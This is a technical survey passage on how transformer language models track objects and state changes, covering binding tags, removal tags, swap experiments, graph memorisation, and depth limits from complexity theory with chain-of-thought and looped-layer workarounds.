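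The steering experiment is more informative. The researchers averaged the last word's vectors over 1,000 grid texts and 1,000 ring texts and took the difference. Adding five times this difference to the vector in new ring texts moved the model's preference 45 percent of the way to the grid, and subtracting it moved the preference the other way. A random vector of the same length moved it by only 2 percent, and a vector computed from shuffled labels moved it by about −1 percent. Llama therefore seems to have a general signal for which graph a text describes, which copying doesn't require. But steering had much less effect on individual links missing from the text, which suggests the model still relies on transitions it has seen. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together.

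A better test for inference is to withhold some transitions from the text. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) did this with a hidden grid. After a long text, the path traced by successive token vectors became straighter in the model's middle layers. This also happened for valid moves that the text had never shown, which literal copying can't explain. However, the result does not show that the model uses these vectors to choose its next word.

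### A map that the model can hardly use

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the map for anything other than continuing the walk. They tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B. When the walk was the beginning of the model's own reply, the models continued it reliably. When it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer, they did so less reliably, even though the map in their vectors was at least as good. This fits the copying account, because an induction head uses the current word to find what to copy, and here the model has to answer from a token other than the last word of the walk.

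In a second task, the walk was followed by examples of a rule that maps each word to the one two cells below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40 percent of the time. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule does not fully explain the errors. The words' vectors also showed the grid less clearly in the examples than in the walk. As with nesting depth in the bracket task, the models did not use much of the information their vectors contained.

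GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading 2025 models that write out their reasoning, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. With explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models tested made almost no mistakes.

### Small-world networks of tokens

In a small-world network, the neighbours of a node tend to be neighbours of each other, yet a short path connects almost any two nodes. Sayeedi (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, claims to prove that the vectors in the deep layers of language models form such networks. The nodes are the tokens of a Wikipedia passage, and an edge joins two tokens if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, exceeds a threshold. These edges are neither attention weights nor relations stated in the text. (In *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), another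 study of small-world networks, the nodes are attention heads.)

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a threshold of 0.81, paths between the least similar words in a passage averaged 4.93 steps. But the paper gives both 7.5 percent and 92.4 percent for how often such a path exists at the same layer and threshold. It also doesn't measure whether neighbours cluster together, which is half of the definition. Even a sound result would be little evidence about objects, because similar vectors for "peach" and "Box B" would not specify that the peach is in the box.

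### Graphs stored in the weights

Llama's grid is temporary. It forms while the model reads one text, and another arrangement of the same words produces a different map. A network can also learn a graph during training and store it in its weights, so the graph is available before the network reads a new text. Knowledge of the peach's location has to be temporary, because the next story may put the peach elsewhere.

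In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026, first released in October 2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues studied graphs that a model memorizes during training. Each graph consists of many separate paths that start from a central node. Given the far end of a path, the model has to name the path's first node after the centre. Training covered every link but only 75 percent of the path questions. Transformers answered the remaining questions with up to 100 percent accuracy, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. Similarly trained models fail even on tiny graphs when the prompt lists the links instead, and the researchers warn against applying conclusions from one setting to the other.

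The researchers contrast two ways to store links. In a lookup table, the nodes have arbitrary vectors $\Phi(u)$ and a separate matrix $W$ records which nodes are linked, so the score for going from $u$ to $v$ is $\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$. Finding the start of a path then takes one lookup per link. In a geometric memory, the score is $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, and the vectors reflect distances in the graph. If all nodes on a path have similar vectors, one comparison finds the start.

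The trained networks had vectors of this geometric kind, even when they had learned only individual links and no paths. The same architectures could learn a lookup table when the researchers froze the node vectors, so a lack of space for one doesn't explain the geometry. On a small graph, the geometry took about 100 training steps to form, compared with two for a lookup table.

However, memorisation does not always produce a map. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained small transformers to name a successor of each node in graphs of 60 nodes. All the models reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The rank correlation between distances in the final-layer vectors and distances in the graph was only 0.038 for chains and rings, but 0.630 for small-world graphs, which are less symmetrical. Part of the disagreement may come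 from the measure, since a simple comparison of distances could miss some maps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that some networks store a graph in a zigzag, with direct neighbours far apart and nodes two links apart close together.

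## What happens when an object's state changes

Binding tags explain how a model finds the peach in Box B as long as nobody moves it. After the swap, matching tags gives the wrong answer. The tags on "apple" and on the first "Box A" still match because cached entries never change, so any correction has to come from later tokens. The two hypotheses differ on when that correction happens.

### What the two hypotheses predict

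If the model updates an object's state while reading, it should have a complete record of the new state after the swap sentence and only need to look it up when a question comes later. If it works out the state only when it reaches the question, then before that it has at most a record that a swap took place.

| Test | Update while reading | Assembly at the question |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the tokens just after the change | Current contents of every affected box | At most the change itself |
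| Probe the last token of the question | Possibly the location of every object | Only the contents of the box in question |
| Copy the vectors just after the change into another story | Later answers about all affected boxes change | Answers change little, or for one box only |
| Trace where the answer word comes from | The updated record | The word's original mention |

Probing the last token is the easiest of these tests, but it isn't decisive. If a model updated its graph as it read but spread it over many tokens, no single vector would need to contain the whole graph, and the probe would fail.

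### Probes for every box and for one box

Tang and colleagues tested these predictions on the version of the box task with seven boxes and up to 12 operations. An operation might put the watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, or move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to list everything in that box. The researchers did most of the work on CodeLlama-13B, and also studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

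Three sets of probes were trained on the vector at the final "the", separately for each layer. The first set predicted the location of each of 100 possible objects. In CodeLlama, its accuracy on mentioned objects stayed below 0.3 at every layer, where chance is about 0.12. The second set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and it reached nearly 0.9. The third set could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the vector does contain some information about the rest of the scene, but that information isn't sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

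The 0.9 is only slightly better than the 0.86 or so that a probe would score by always answering "no", since with seven boxes, roughly six of every seven mentioned objects are somewhere else. Recall and precision are more informative. At the final "the", the probes found 63 percent of the objects that were in the box, and 57 percent of the objects they placed there belonged there. At the box number two tokens earlier, the figures were only 36 and 9 percent. The model seems to assemble the contents of the box in the last few words of the text.

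Tang and colleagues also looked for updated contents at the box numbers inside the operation sentences, before any question. The probes found 29 percent of the objects in CodeLlama and 51 percent in Llama, and at most 15 percent of their placements were right. This test is more relevant to whether models update state while reading, but the researchers probed only the last layer, whose output later tokens don't use. A record that later tokens could use would have to be in a lower layer.

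Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, probed a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B using stories in which people carry objects from place to place. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the ball is now in the garden, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention the ball. A linear probe on the vector at the end of each sentence placed the objects correctly 42.0 percent of the time. Liu then built a decoder that keeps its own record from sentence to sentence and contains the rule that carried objects move with their carrier, which raised accuracy to 98.1 percent.

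That doesn't show that the model tracks the ball, because the decoder was doing the tracking. When Liu gave the same decoder only the input vectors of each sentence's words, before any layer of the model had processed them, it scored 98.5 percent. The decoder needed only the most recent event from the language model. A nonlinear probe without a memory of its own got even the people's locations right only 50.9 percent of the time, so Liu's results give no sign that the model keeps a running record at the ends of sentences.

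### Earlier states do not come first

A model could also do all the computation at the last token and still apply the changes in order. Its lower layers would represent the box's initial state, the next layers would apply the first operation, and so on up to the current state. Probes for earlier states should then be most accurate in earlier layers.

Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict what the box had contained one, two or more operations earlier, and tested them on stories that the model answered correctly. Accuracy for these earlier states rose in about the same layers as accuracy for the final state and was lower, as one would expect if the probes were detecting the overlap between old and new contents. The model seems to collect the relevant sentences in parallel, unlike small transformers that other researchers trained on permutations. Tang and colleagues suspect that the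 difference comes from the wording of their task, in which each operation names the object it affects, so the model can find the right words without computing the intermediate states.

A more basic worry is that CodeLlama is bad at the task. When one operation affected the box in question, it gave exactly the right contents in 5.1 percent of cases, or 12.6 percent excluding empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8 percent, but 91.3 percent when the prompt began with two worked examples. The probing experiments used prompts without examples, so they may describe how the 70B model handles the task when it does poorly. Whether it works the same way at 91 percent accuracy is an open question. The experiments on single operations are more reliable, since CodeLlama's first word was right in 84 percent of stories where someone removes an object and 91 percent of stories where someone adds one.

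### Adding an object

Putting the watch into Box 1 doesn't cancel anything. It creates a second binding to the same box, and path patching showed that CodeLlama treats it much like the first. In both cases four groups of heads work in sequence:

1. At the earlier mention of the box, heads in low layers store the order tag of the object that goes with it.
2. At the box number in the question, other heads attend back to that mention and fetch the tag.
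3. At the last token, a third group reads the tag from the box number.
4. The fourth group uses it to find the object and raises that word's score.

This is the lookback mechanism again. The model uses many of the same heads for descriptions and "put" sentences in the last two steps, but few of the same heads in the first two. Tang and colleagues could still substitute one set of first-step heads for the other with little loss, so those heads do the same job in both cases.

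When a sentence puts new objects into a box that already holds some, CodeLlama usually lists either the objects from the opening description or those added later, but not both. It gives the full set only about 19 percent of the time, although 91 percent of the objects it names are correct. One would expect this pattern if the model had two separate bindings and had to gather both at the end. If it had revised the box's contents when it read the "put" sentence, the old and new objects should appear together in the answer.

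### The removal tag

Removal is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared the score a model gives a word with and without a removal sentence in the story. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, perhaps because it makes the task clearer. The removed object's score rose least, so the object dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, but by less, when it was removed from a box the question didn't ask about. The researchers found this side effect in most of the models they tested from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, including some not trained on code.

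They concluded that the model tags the object as removed, and that this tag later suppresses the object's name whichever box the question asks about. This shortcut gives correct answers in the original stories because each kind of object occurs only once, so an object removed from its box is not in any other box.

To find the tag, the researchers trained a probe for each of the 700 pairs of object and box to classify the object as never in the box, in the box, or removed from it. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes gave the right answer at both "jar" and "2", most clearly around layers 5 to 10. The researchers then erased the tag by deleting the probes' directions from the vector. Erasing it at "jar" brought the jar back into the model's answer and left the other objects in place. Erasing it at "2" did not bring the jar back, and neither did reversing the tag or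 strengthening the signal for "in the box" at that token.

So the model has information about which box the jar left, but the tag that affects its answer is attached only to the jar. For additions, by contrast, the signal that the watch is in Box 1 had its clearest effect at the box number.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

A tag that ignores the box should cause errors in stories where the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories of each of three kinds:

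- **Removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain it.
- **Two of a kind.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Someone removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
- **Return.** Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

The failure rate below is how often the model wrongly left the object out. The repair rate is how often erasing the tag at whichever single layer worked best brought the object back in those cases.

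| Story | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Return | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The researchers predicted these errors from the network's internals before looking for them in its answers, which is good evidence that the tag is real. The two-pill case is the cleanest evidence. In the hat story, the instruction is impossible to follow, so a human reader might also assume that the writer had mixed up the boxes and meant the hat to be removed.

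The removal tag only partly explains what happens when the peach is removed and then put back. Erasing the tag repaired only 24 percent of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to register that the "put" came after the "remove". Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed here, so its repair rate of 50 percent is based on a handful of cases. If its removal tag always suppressed the peach, the model would have left the peach out of Box 0. A later addition evidently outweighs an earlier removal in this model, but the experiments don't show how.

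### Which tag weakens

The probes' accuracy in detecting the tags at the box number fell steadily from the first sentences to the last, while their accuracy at the object stayed about the same. Accuracy at the object was nearly perfect when the researchers excluded "move" sentences, where the model reads the object before it reads which box comes next. Erasing the removal tag at the object worked equally well wherever in the text the removal occurred.

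Tang and colleagues suggest that the fading tag explains why models track objects better with a chain of thought, which breaks a long history into shorter stretches. Their interventions make this doubtful for removals, because the model uses a different tag from the one that fades. The explanation is more plausible for additions, which depend on the signal at the box number.

The tags also do not accumulate as the text goes on; each removal stays recorded in its own sentence. If they did accumulate, then after "Remove the apple from Box 1. Remove the banana from Box 2", the apple's removal would be readable at the end of the second sentence. But probes trained to read the status of every object mentioned so far did little better than guessing among the three answers.

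### A swap that redirects the search

Oh and Demberg studied a change that doesn't name any object, which makes it closer to the story of the apple and the peach. In their example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. The next instruction is to swap the items of Box S and Box R, and the question is which item Box R contains.

Suppose the three pairs have the binding tags 0, 1 and 2. On update while reading, the model would re-encode the boxes at the swap, so that Box R goes with the sock and Box S with the rabbit. Oh and Demberg propose that the original pairs stay as they are and that the swap changes only which tag the model looks for. Write $\rho(k)$ for the tag that the model looks for when the question names the box with tag $k$. If the swap involves the boxes with tags $i$ and $j$, then

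$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i,$$

and every other box keeps its own tag. Here $i$ is 0 and $j$ is 1. Box R has tag 0, which the swap turns into 1, and the object with tag 1 in the first part of the story is the sock. A question about Box S leads from 1 to 0 and so to the rabbit. Box T keeps tag 2 and the toy. At no point does the model need a representation of the sock in Box R.

Patching in Gemma 2 9B supported this account. The researchers changed one word at a time and traced which positions carried the difference to the answer. Information about the boxes took effect mainly from the swap sentence onwards and passed through the question. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the last token, in later layers. If the model had stored a new record at the swap, the information about the sock should have passed through that record.

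They then used path patching to find the heads responsible, and switched off all the others by fixing their outputs at average values. Guessing among three candidates gives an accuracy of about 0.33.

| Model | All heads | Selected heads only | Equally many random heads | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
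| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

In Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 6 percent of the attention heads are enough to get most answers right. But with only these heads, the right answer's score led its rivals' by 2.76, down from 8.87, so the other heads normally add a good deal.

One group of 17 heads at the last token appears to point to the answer's position in the list. To test this, Oh and Demberg wrote a second story in which the answer was the first object in the list instead of the second. They copied only the attention pattern of these heads from the second story into the original. If the heads point to a position, the model should now favour the rabbit, the first object in the original story. The rabbit's score rose by 6.79, which multiplies its odds against a word with an unchanged score by nearly 900. In a control, the second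 story had different objects but the answer was in the same position. Copying the attention pattern from that story raised the score of its answer, "egg", by only 0.26 in the original. The heads therefore carry the answer's position and hardly any information about which object is there.

Changing the tags inside these heads had a similar effect. When the researchers shifted the query's tag from the original pair to the other pair, the heads' main focus moved to the other pair in 47 percent of cases. When they also shifted the tag in the matching keys, this fell to 12 percent, not far from the 6 percent for a random change.

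### What the model computes before the question

The model starts processing the text before the assembly at the question. By the end of the swap sentence, it has bound each object to its box and stored something about the swap. In the stories of Tang and colleagues, it has also tagged objects as present or removed in each sentence. These tags appear in low layers, so the heads at any later token can use them.

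To test how far this preparation goes, Oh and Demberg copied the vector at the full stop after the swap from one story into another, then asked about each of the three boxes. The copy had a noticeable effect on the answer for only one box. If the vector had contained the whole new arrangement, all three answers should have moved towards the other story. Copying the vector at the end of the question did change the answers for all three boxes. The results were similar with five boxes and a second, irrelevant swap.

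The strong effect at the end of the question is expected, since by then the vector contains most of what determines the answer. The weak effect at the full stop is more informative, but it comes from patching a single token. The model could have spread the new arrangement over "Box S", "Box R" and the full stop, in which case changing one of the three might do little. The experiment on who can observe whom showed that some information moves only when researchers patch two places together. To rule out a distributed update, they would have to copy the vectors for the whole swap sentence at once and ask about every box.

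The evidence so far favours a middle position, in which the model records individual changes as it reads and applies the relevant ones when a question arrives. This agrees with part of the graph proposal, because the link between Box R and the sock forms only when attention at the last token compares tags from different places. It conflicts with the idea that the graph is up to date before a question arrives.

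### Values that users change in conversation

Later work found much the same pattern in dialogues, which are less artificial than stories about boxes. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models from four families, with up to about 70 billion parameters, in conversations about tasks such as making a booking. A user might ask for a hotel in the north and later switch to the centre. The model has to turn the user's current wishes into a database query.

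Just before the model wrote its query, linear probes could tell fairly well which fields were involved, such as area or price, but could recover their values only 18 to 31 percent of the time. At the words where the user had stated those values, three turns earlier, the probes recovered them 96 to 99 percent of the time. When Dokme and Heck then supplied the field's name, the same probes recovered the value at the next position 62 to 94 percent of the time. Naming the field plays the same role as naming the box in the question, since the value becomes available only afterwards.

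After a user changed a value, both the old and new values remained readable at the positions where they appeared. Probes at the last position before the query barely distinguished the current value from the old one. In one set of dialogues, their accuracy was 51 to 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and nonlinear probes did no better.

Yet on the cases that the probe got wrong, three of the larger models correctly picked the current value 76 to 82 percent of the time. The low scores of Tang and colleagues' probes for every box might likewise understate what the model can work out. The main evidence comes from the interventions and the errors they predict.

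Dokme and Heck also blocked attention to the words that stated a value. This reduced the model's support for the value by 14.66 on a logarithmic scale if the value was still current, and by 6.31 if the user had since replaced it. The old value still influences the model after an update, but less than before.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reassigned a variable and asked for its latest value. Of 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. If each update overwrote the model's record of the variable, the old value would be gone and the model would not make such errors.

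Using dialogues about users' preferences, Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe at the position where the model answers. Even when Qwen answered with an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent. This seems to contradict Dokme and Heck, whose probes could barely identify the current value. The results most likely differ because Guo and colleagues' question had already named the variable, so the model had begun to gather information about it. The studies also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

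Guo and colleagues also tried to correct errors by copying parts of a successful run into a failed one. In Qwen, copying vectors from late layers restored more than 70 percent of the lost preference for the right answer, while copying them from early and middle layers restored none of it. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, they replaced the key at the update. This corrected 92.8 percent of the failures if the question came immediately, but only 8.7 percent if the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. If later tokens simply read a finished result from the update, the correction should have lasted.

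### Ordinary stories and newer models

None of the experiments on networks' internal vectors covers the strongest current models, because outside researchers cannot inspect those models' vectors. The models' answers give some indirect evidence. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between storage slots, and asked for the present state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, though nine of its attempts reached the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt stated the current contents directly, so the difficulty was in working out the state. Researchers can't tell from the scores when the models tried to do this.

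Short, natural stories are much easier. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, a character tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a basket and a drawer. People chose the right location 79.3 percent of the time. A model with 410 million parameters did about as well, and two models with around 70 billion were nearly perfect. Replacing the objects with invented words changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points.

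These results show that poor scores on the seven-box task do not mean models are generally bad at following objects. But they are not evidence that models update an object's state while reading. Whenever an object moves, the story names both the object and its new place, so a model can answer where the object is by finding the last sentence about it and copying the destination. Nobody has yet tested whether models use the removal tag, or anything like it, in such stories.

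The swap is more demanding because it names no objects, but in Oh and Demberg's experiments only one swap affected the answer. If a second swap exchanges the contents of Box S and Box T, a question about Box T leads first to Box S and then, through the earlier swap, to Box R and the rabbit. The model has to apply the later swap first, then use the result to apply the earlier one.

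## How many successive changes a fixed number of layers can follow

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers however many swaps a story contains. When each swap depends on the result of the one before it, the model has to compute the whole chain within those layers or shorten the chain.

### Why each new state sits higher

Write $x_t$ for the $t$-th change in a text and $s_t$ for the state after it. In general the new state depends on the old state and the change:

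$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Suppose a model has computed $s_1$ by layer 5 of the token that ends the first swap. Later tokens can read this result only in layer 6 and above, so the model can compute $s_2$ at layer 6 at the earliest and $s_3$ at layer 7. As Mozer and colleagues point out, each new state must be computed at a higher layer than the last, until the network has no layers left. Even at one layer per change, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, could follow only 34 changes in this way.

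A result can also come too late to be useful even when many layers remain, as with the word "bank" in the fishing story. Mozer and colleagues' diagram shows the model settling on "riverbank" at layer 6, so the first five layers at every later token cannot use that meaning. The diagram simplifies an experiment on Gemma 2 9B, and its chain has only two steps, settling the meaning and then using it.

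Successive changes use up layers only when each change depends on the result of the one before. If a story names the apple's new place at every move, only the last move matters. Mozer and colleagues add that a model can split the state into parts, such as the locations of two people, and update each part separately.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes by what the new value depends on, with variables in a computer program as the model:

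| New value | In a program | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | The apple is in Box A and stays there |
| Replaced by a stated value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Someone moves the apple to Box B |
| Computed from the old value | x = x + 5 | Someone adds five apples to Box A |
| Taken from another variable | swap x and y | Someone swaps the contents of two boxes |

Long chains of dependence come from counting and swapping. To see how common they are in real code, the researchers took short Python functions from the CruxEval benchmark and counted the steps at which altering a variable could affect the final result. The functions fell largely into two groups, one where almost no step mattered and one where nearly all did. Such chains therefore occur in real code as well as in theoretical examples.

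### Combining changes in pairs

A model can shorten the chain if it combines the changes with each other before applying them to anything. Take three cups, A, B and C, which stand at the left, middle and right. Someone makes eight swaps: left–middle, middle–right, left–right, left–middle, middle–right, middle–right, left–middle and left–right. Following them in order takes eight steps:

ABC → BAC → BCA → ACB → CAB → CBA → CAB → ACB → BCA

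But we can work out the combined effect of two consecutive swaps without knowing where any cup is. Swapping the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, moves the leftmost cup to the right end and the other two one place to the left. This is a left shift, and its opposite is a right shift.

| Round | Swaps combined | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Left shift |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | Left shift |
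| 1 | 5 and 6 | No change |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | Right shift |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Right shift |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | Right shift |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | Left shift |

With three cups, two left shifts equal one right shift, and two right shifts equal one left shift. A left shift turns ABC into BCA, which is the right answer after three rounds instead of eight steps. This works because rearrangements are associative, so as long as they stay in order, it doesn't matter which neighbours are combined first. In general, $n$ changes take $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds, so a thousand changes take ten.

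All the combinations in one round happen at different positions, so a transformer can do them in the same layer. Until the final round, the vector at the eighth swap represents a rearrangement, such as "right shift", not the location of cup A. A probe for cup locations would find none there, even though the model is tracking the swaps correctly.

### How many layers this takes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can carry out this scheme for anything with a fixed, finite number of states. A network with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers can determine whether $n$ changes lead to a given state. That is 33 layers for 128 changes (Gemma 3 4B has 34) and 77 layers for 262,144 changes (Llama-3.1-70B has 80).

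The theorem says that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and the proof uses a simplified form of attention that splits its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also trained ordinary transformers on rearrangements of five objects, with up to 1,024 in a row. They recorded the longest sequence at which each network still had at least 95 percent accuracy. For networks with 6 to 24 layers, the number of layers $d$ needed for length $n$ was close to

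$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

On this line, 12 layers can follow about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the number of rearrangements requires roughly five more layers, close to the four in the theorem. Lengthening the vectors helped much less. With six layers, each doubling of vector length added only about seven rearrangements.

The same idea works for following links through a graph, such as inferring that a key is in the kitchen because it is in a purse, the purse is in a drawer and the drawer is in the kitchen. If the model has found all pairs of nodes joined by a path of at most four links, it can join two such paths to find all pairs within eight links. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers are enough to decide whether a path connects two nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes. However, the network needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or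 a million for 100 nodes, and some of its heads must read later tokens, which heads in a decoder-only model cannot do.

### What the limits assume

The logarithmic schemes show how many layers are enough. Whether a fixed number could be enough for text of any length is a question about two classes of problems in complexity theory, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, gates that can take majority votes, and a gate count that grows no faster than a power of the input length. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

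Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through sequences of every length. Nearly all complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

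The impossibility argument applies only to five or more objects, so the three-cup example illustrates how pairing works but not the impossibility. Tracking three cups is within TC⁰, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves that an idealised transformer of fixed depth can do it at any length. That transformer needs numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. In one standard analysis, an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of bits per number can handle only values that are set once, if it has to work at every length.

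In autumn 2026, AI systems settled many open questions in complexity theory, and some long-standing assumptions turned out to be false. *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an OpenAI model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned how long a certain logic puzzle takes to solve. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. Neither result decides whether shallow circuits with majority gates (TC⁰) can do everything that NC¹ circuits can. The November 2026 paper on the hierarchy still depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they are equal, this argument for a limit fails, but the logarithmic constructions and the training results still hold.

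### Two procedures that trained models learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside trained networks for signs of pairwise combination. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text. They trained it further to follow sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the current order after each one. Twelve layers are too few to apply 100 changes one by one, but combining the changes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, takes only seven rounds.

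To tell the procedures apart, the researchers used two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. At a chosen layer, they copied the vectors of the first few positions from one run into the other and checked whether the final answer changed to match the run they had copied from. If the model applies rearrangements one by one, the effect of the first moves one position per layer. With pairing, it reaches position 2 after one round, position 4 after two and position 8 after three, so the number of positions the researchers need to copy should double each round.

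Li and colleagues found the doubling. Probe results were consistent with this, since the number of positions at which probes could recover the current order also grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. They call this procedure the associative algorithm, after the associative scan, a standard method in parallel computing.

Other networks first narrowed down the possible orders by finding the parity of the overall rearrangement, which is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. For example, eight swaps of three cups can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, because the other three orders take an odd number. A network can find the parity by counting the odd rearrangements in any order, so early layers can do this for the whole sequence at once. These networks then used something like the associative scan to choose among the remaining orders.

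Several findings support this account:

- Probes could read the parity from early layers in these networks. In the purely associative ones, they could read it only at the last layer or not at all.
- Some early heads in the parity networks attended mainly to odd rearrangements.
- Copying vectors at intermediate layers restored only part of the answer, and the resulting errors were orders with the wrong parity.
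- With three objects, the six possible orders formed a triangular prism in the late layers. One direction separated even from odd, and the other two separated three clusters.

Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary for the proposed procedures but do not prove that a network follows those procedures exactly. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of the fixed-depth method that theory allows for three objects.

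Both kinds of network were accurate up to the training length of 100, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer sequences. The associative networks generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. The parity networks kept the parity correct on much longer sequences than the full order, so the failure was in the second stage. Neither kind had learned a rule that works at every length, as one would expect from a fixed number of rounds.

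The order of the training examples alone could determine which procedure a network learned. Pythia models usually learned the associative procedure if they had been pretrained on ordinary text and the parity procedure if they had not, while GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Training a network to predict parity first made it more likely to learn the parity procedure.

These networks update the state as they read, unlike the pretrained models in the box experiments. But they were trained to give the current order after every change, which predicting ordinary text rarely requires. The result shows that a transformer can learn to keep a state up to date over 100 changes. It gives little reason to think that a model trained to predict ordinary text will do so unprompted.

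### Writing the state down

A model can get around the depth limit by writing the state as tokens. If it writes "BAC" after the first swap of the cups, that text enters the network at the bottom layer, and the next step only has to apply one swap to it. Each step uses the same few layers, so the model can keep going until the context is full. This is why a chain of thought lets a transformer compute things it otherwise could not.

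The model has to write many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ stays within TC⁰, although the same number of extra layers would be enough to track any finite state. Writing out the order of five objects after each of 1,000 changes takes about 5,000 tokens. Qasim and colleagues give a cache size of 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3 4B, so the cache for those tokens would take up 680 megabytes.

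Errors also add up. If each written step is right 99.9 percent of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right only 37 percent of the time. This may be part of why strong models still fail at long chains. StateBench, from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models could give the final values of a set of variables. They did well when the text set each variable once or overwrote it with a stated value. When the text required counting or swapped values between variables, their accuracy fell to chance as the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

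Mozer and colleagues call chain of thought a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. A reader of a novel, for example, does not have to keep repeating how two characters are related. They also use a number-guessing game to show that writing a state down doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. But a written state remains in the context for every later token, and it is the only kind discussed here that a person can read directly.

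### Repeating layers

Another way to follow more changes is to run the same block of layers more times on longer texts, which adds depth without adding weights. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that one such looped network can track any finite state at every length. For $n$ changes, it repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times and ends with nine more. For 1,000 changes, it therefore runs 89 layers using the weights of 17. A network built only for that length would need 45 layers.

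Looping takes extra computation, and someone or something has to choose the number of repetitions. Mozer and colleagues also stress that looping makes a network deeper but doesn't remove the depth limit. However often the block repeats, the network still processes all positions in parallel, and a state that can depend in any way on the previous one must still be computed in a higher layer. The method is easy to add to existing models. Some researchers have looped the layers of trained models with little or no further training.

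### Carrying the state forward

A recurrent design removes the limit by sending a result from a deep layer back to a shallow layer at the next token, as the hand-built network of Smolensky and colleagues did. The state returns to the bottom after every change, so the chain of changes can be any length.

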